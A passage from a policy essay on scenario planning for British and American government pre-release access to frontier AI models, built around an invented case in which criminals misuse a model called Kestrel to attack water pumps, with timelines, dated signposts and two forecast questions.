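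Unlikely combinations should stay in the matrix. If Britain compels access while the United States rations models, a developer may receive contradictory orders from two allied governments. Both would try to avoid this, but the case is useful for testing a policy.

### Three openings

In November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). The three invented openings below lead to such an attack.

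The scenarios differ only in government access. In each, an American company called Northgate starts using a model named Kestrel internally on 4 January 2028 and gives it to its first customers on 3 April, which is day 0. Kestrel can exploit an unknown flaw in the software that controls British water pumps. Criminals with a customer account use it to attack the pumps on day 20.

#### Broad but revocable

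On 4 March 2028, the British institute receives Kestrel, the ninth frontier model it has tested in a year. The institute has agreements with every large American developer, and none requires notice. The testers start with the cyber tasks because a call from Washington ended their previous test after four days.

#### Deep but confined to one government

On 4 January 2028, twelve American officials start work in a locked room at Northgate's headquarters, with Kestrel's weights and training records. Their British colleagues have only read about the model in a newspaper. The British government has asked for access twice, and the American government has promised it for the summer.

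#### Compelled but late

On 3 April 2028, Northgate's first customers log in to Kestrel, a model that no government has tested. The same day, a British regulator sends the company a legal demand for access. The law allows five days to comply, and Northgate's lawyers use all five.

### What officials know in the same emergency

To compare the openings, suppose British testers need 12 days to find and report the flaw, the software company needs 7 days to repair it, and the water companies need 14 days to install the repair. If nobody finds the flaw before the attack, British investigators need 5 days to trace it afterwards.

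In the second opening, American officials find the flaw on day −70, and American water companies finish installing the repair on day −49. Washington keeps the flaw and the repair secret until the day after the attack, when it shares both with Britain. The first opening has two versions, depending on whether Washington ends access before the British testers find anything.

| British access | Testers receive Kestrel | Officials learn of the flaw | Water companies finish the repair |
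|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, and it lasts | Day −30 | Day −18 | Day 3 |
| Broad, but withdrawn before the tests produce a result | Day −30 | Day 25 | Day 46 |
| Deep, but only for the Americans | Not before the attack | Day 21 | Day 35 |
| Compelled but late | Day 5 | Day 17 | Day 38 |

British water companies get the repair by day 20 only under lasting access before release. The late legal power gives officials three days' warning, enough to tell some companies to disconnect their pumps from the internet. But earlier warning doesn't necessarily lead to an earlier repair. The repair takes three days longer here than in the American-only case, where a repair already existed.

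The comparison depends on the date of the attack. If the criminals waited until day 40, the late legal power would also get the repair installed in time, but in the American-only case Washington would still share it only after the attack. If the criminals attacked on day 2, Britain would be unprotected in all four cases. So a writer should try several dates before concluding that one kind of access is best.

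Northgate also releases Kestrel on the same day in every version. This keeps the comparison fair but may be unrealistic, since officials who had spent three months inside the company might have persuaded it to delay the release. The writer can add such effects in a second draft, after working out what difference earlier knowledge makes by itself.

### Making access change during a scenario

The events of 2026, together with the slow introduction of Europe's AI Act, suggest how long different changes take.

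| Change | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A government takes a model off the market | The export letter of 12 June 2026 | Hours |
| The same government reverses itself | Commerce lifted the controls by 1 July | At most 19 days |
| An ally misses a model, then announces that access is back | Mythos 5.1, 1 September to 12 October 2026 | 41 days |
| Officials design a voluntary framework | Executive Order 14409, 2 June to 1 August 2026 | 60 days |
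| A new legal power becomes usable | The EU's AI Act, August 2024 to August 2026 | Two years |

A government can lose access in hours, regain it in weeks and wait years for a legal right to it. These times are rough guides because each comes from a single example. The 41-day figure also measures the time until an announcement rather than until a test.

A change in access needs a trigger, such as an unexpectedly capable model, an accident during testing or a dispute between a company and a minister. The same trigger can expand or restrict access. A model that is unusually good at hacking gives an allied government more reason to ask for access and Washington more reason to withhold it. The writer should say which official decides and what that official wants, because "tensions rise" doesn't explain why access ended.

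The earlier estimate of 0.28 interruptions per developer-year implies a 57% chance that at least one of three developers interrupts British access within a year. The 95% interval runs from about 10% to 95%, so the estimate is too uncertain to determine how many interruptions a scenario should include. But it suggests that a five-year scenario in which Britain never misses a model needs an explanation, such as a treaty.

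Capacity can change separately from access. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists another £120 million for UK AISI in the autumn Budget and a new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. A scenario should allow time for hiring before the money produces more tests. The credits don't count as pre-deployment access unless they cover unreleased models, which techUK's summary doesn't specify.

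### Dated signposts

A signpost is an event that helps an observer judge which scenario is becoming more likely. Each signpost should have a date and a stated effect on the codes.

| Date | Event | Possible effect on the codes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Companies in the White House accord are due to have an internal team and an external auditor | None, unless the government receives the findings, which would be depth 0 |
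| 3 January 2027 | The current Congress ends and a new one begins | Sponsors must reintroduce any access bill that hasn't passed |
| 31 January 2027 | Board committees are due to meet under the accord | None, unless the government receives their reviews |
| 1 to 12 February 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force's report is due | A new legal basis only if a law or rule follows |
| No fixed date | British legislation on AI | Britain could move from Guest to Inspector |

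The January committees would be part of each company's own board, though they could easily be mistaken for a new oversight body. The White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board" review its own compliance. Because the statement says only "will aim to", a company could miss the January date without clearly breaking a promise.

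The February date depends on when the 120-day clock started. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal AI task force, on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported on 15 October that it had adopted its charter. The next day, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) described it as starting work. The 120 days end on 1 February if counted from the announcement, or on 12 February if counted from the report of the charter.

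The report must cover the risks and opportunities of AI, the role of the federal government and the reporting of incidents, according to Reuters reporting in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). None of these topics requires a recommendation on access. Daws wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) that Jay Clayton, the force's leader, might let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. If such a body tested models and sent officials only its reports, the government's depth code would be 0.

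One of Britain's two possible routes to a law is an AI Safety and Security Bill. A House of Commons committee wants the bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses. It also wants a regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could delay or prohibit a release.

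The government's own proposal may move faster. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The article is a comment piece, so a coder should read the clause itself to check whether it covers unreleased models.

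An international agreement is another possibility. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One of its proposed principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. To change the revocability code, the compact would have to bind the US government, not just endorse that principle.

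### Two forecast questions

A forecast question needs a deadline and a rule that two people would apply the same way, and "Will the United States get tougher on AI testing?" has neither.

The first question is: "Will the Super Intelligence Force publicly recommend compulsory government access to unreleased frontier models by 31 March 2027?"

- It resolves "yes" if the force or the White House publishes a report or official summary by that date that recommends a law or regulation requiring at least some developers to let a federal body use their models before release.
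- It resolves "no" if the published text contains no such recommendation, or if neither publishes one in time.
- Leaked drafts, voluntary tests, incident reports and access for private auditors don't count.

The deadline allows at least six weeks for delay. Forecasters should also record whether the report came out, because a secret report that recommended compulsory access would still produce a "no".

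The second question is "Will a British law give a public body the power to demand access to an unreleased AI model by 31 December 2027?"

- It resolves "yes" if an Act receives Royal Assent (the final step in making a law) by that date and includes a penalty for refusal. The Act or its official explanatory notes must show that the power covers models that have no outside users yet. The power need not be in force.
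- It resolves "no" if the law covers only documents or models already on sale, or if no such Act passes.
- If the text is unclear, a minister's statement to Parliament before the deadline settles the matter. Without one, the answer is "no".

Proposing a clause doesn't count because ministers can withdraw it. In a scenario, a "yes" would change Britain's code to Inspector once the power came into force, which could be months or years later.

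### Does access need its own variable?

One objection is that access is too fine a detail for long scenarios. It can change in a few weeks, and nobody can predict which agreements will exist in 2030. The Government Office for Science similarly avoided tracking individual models because the details could soon be out of date.

This is a good argument against using the full code sheet as far out as 2030, but a weaker one against using the four states. "Take-Off" is itself set around 2030 and specifies who gets the leading systems first and roughly how long the others wait. A writer could use the full sheet for the first year or two and only the states after that.

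The objection that access depends on political will is harder to answer. A government that takes AI seriously will probably negotiate agreements, hire testers and pass laws, so a scenario with separate lines for will and access may count the same thing twice. The Government Office for Science advises that the main uncertainties in a scenario should be independent. Britain's apparent success in October 2026 also fits the objection, since ministers worked to restore access and then announced that they had succeeded.

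But a government's will often didn't match its access in 2026. Britain wanted to test Mythos 5.1 and couldn't. American officials had tested Anthropic's models but reportedly made little use of the results when they restricted two of the models. The EU had a strong law but no known early access to GPT-6 Astra. Will is an especially poor guide to access when the developer is in another country, because access also depends on what that country's government wants.

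The Government Office for Science doesn't apply its own advice strictly either. In its update, it separated job losses from AI adoption so that readers wouldn't confuse AI's effect on work with how widely people use it, although the two are clearly related. It also describes how each uncertainty affects the others. A more realistic requirement is that two variables can take different values in a believable future, and access and will plainly meet it.

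A writer could check whether access needs its own variable by coding will and access for, say, 20 combinations of government and year. If a government's will predicted its access state in 18 or 19 of them, a separate variable for access would add little. Different people should code the two, because a coder who knows that a government got access may be inclined to rate its will as strong.

A writer can also leave access out when it makes no difference to the story. In a scenario about wages, for example, it may not matter which officials tested a model. To check, the writer can change a government from Guest to Outsider and see whether any official, company or possible victim would act differently. If none would, the writer can drop the variable. In the water-pump scenario, this change delays the repair from day 3 to day 46, so access should stay.
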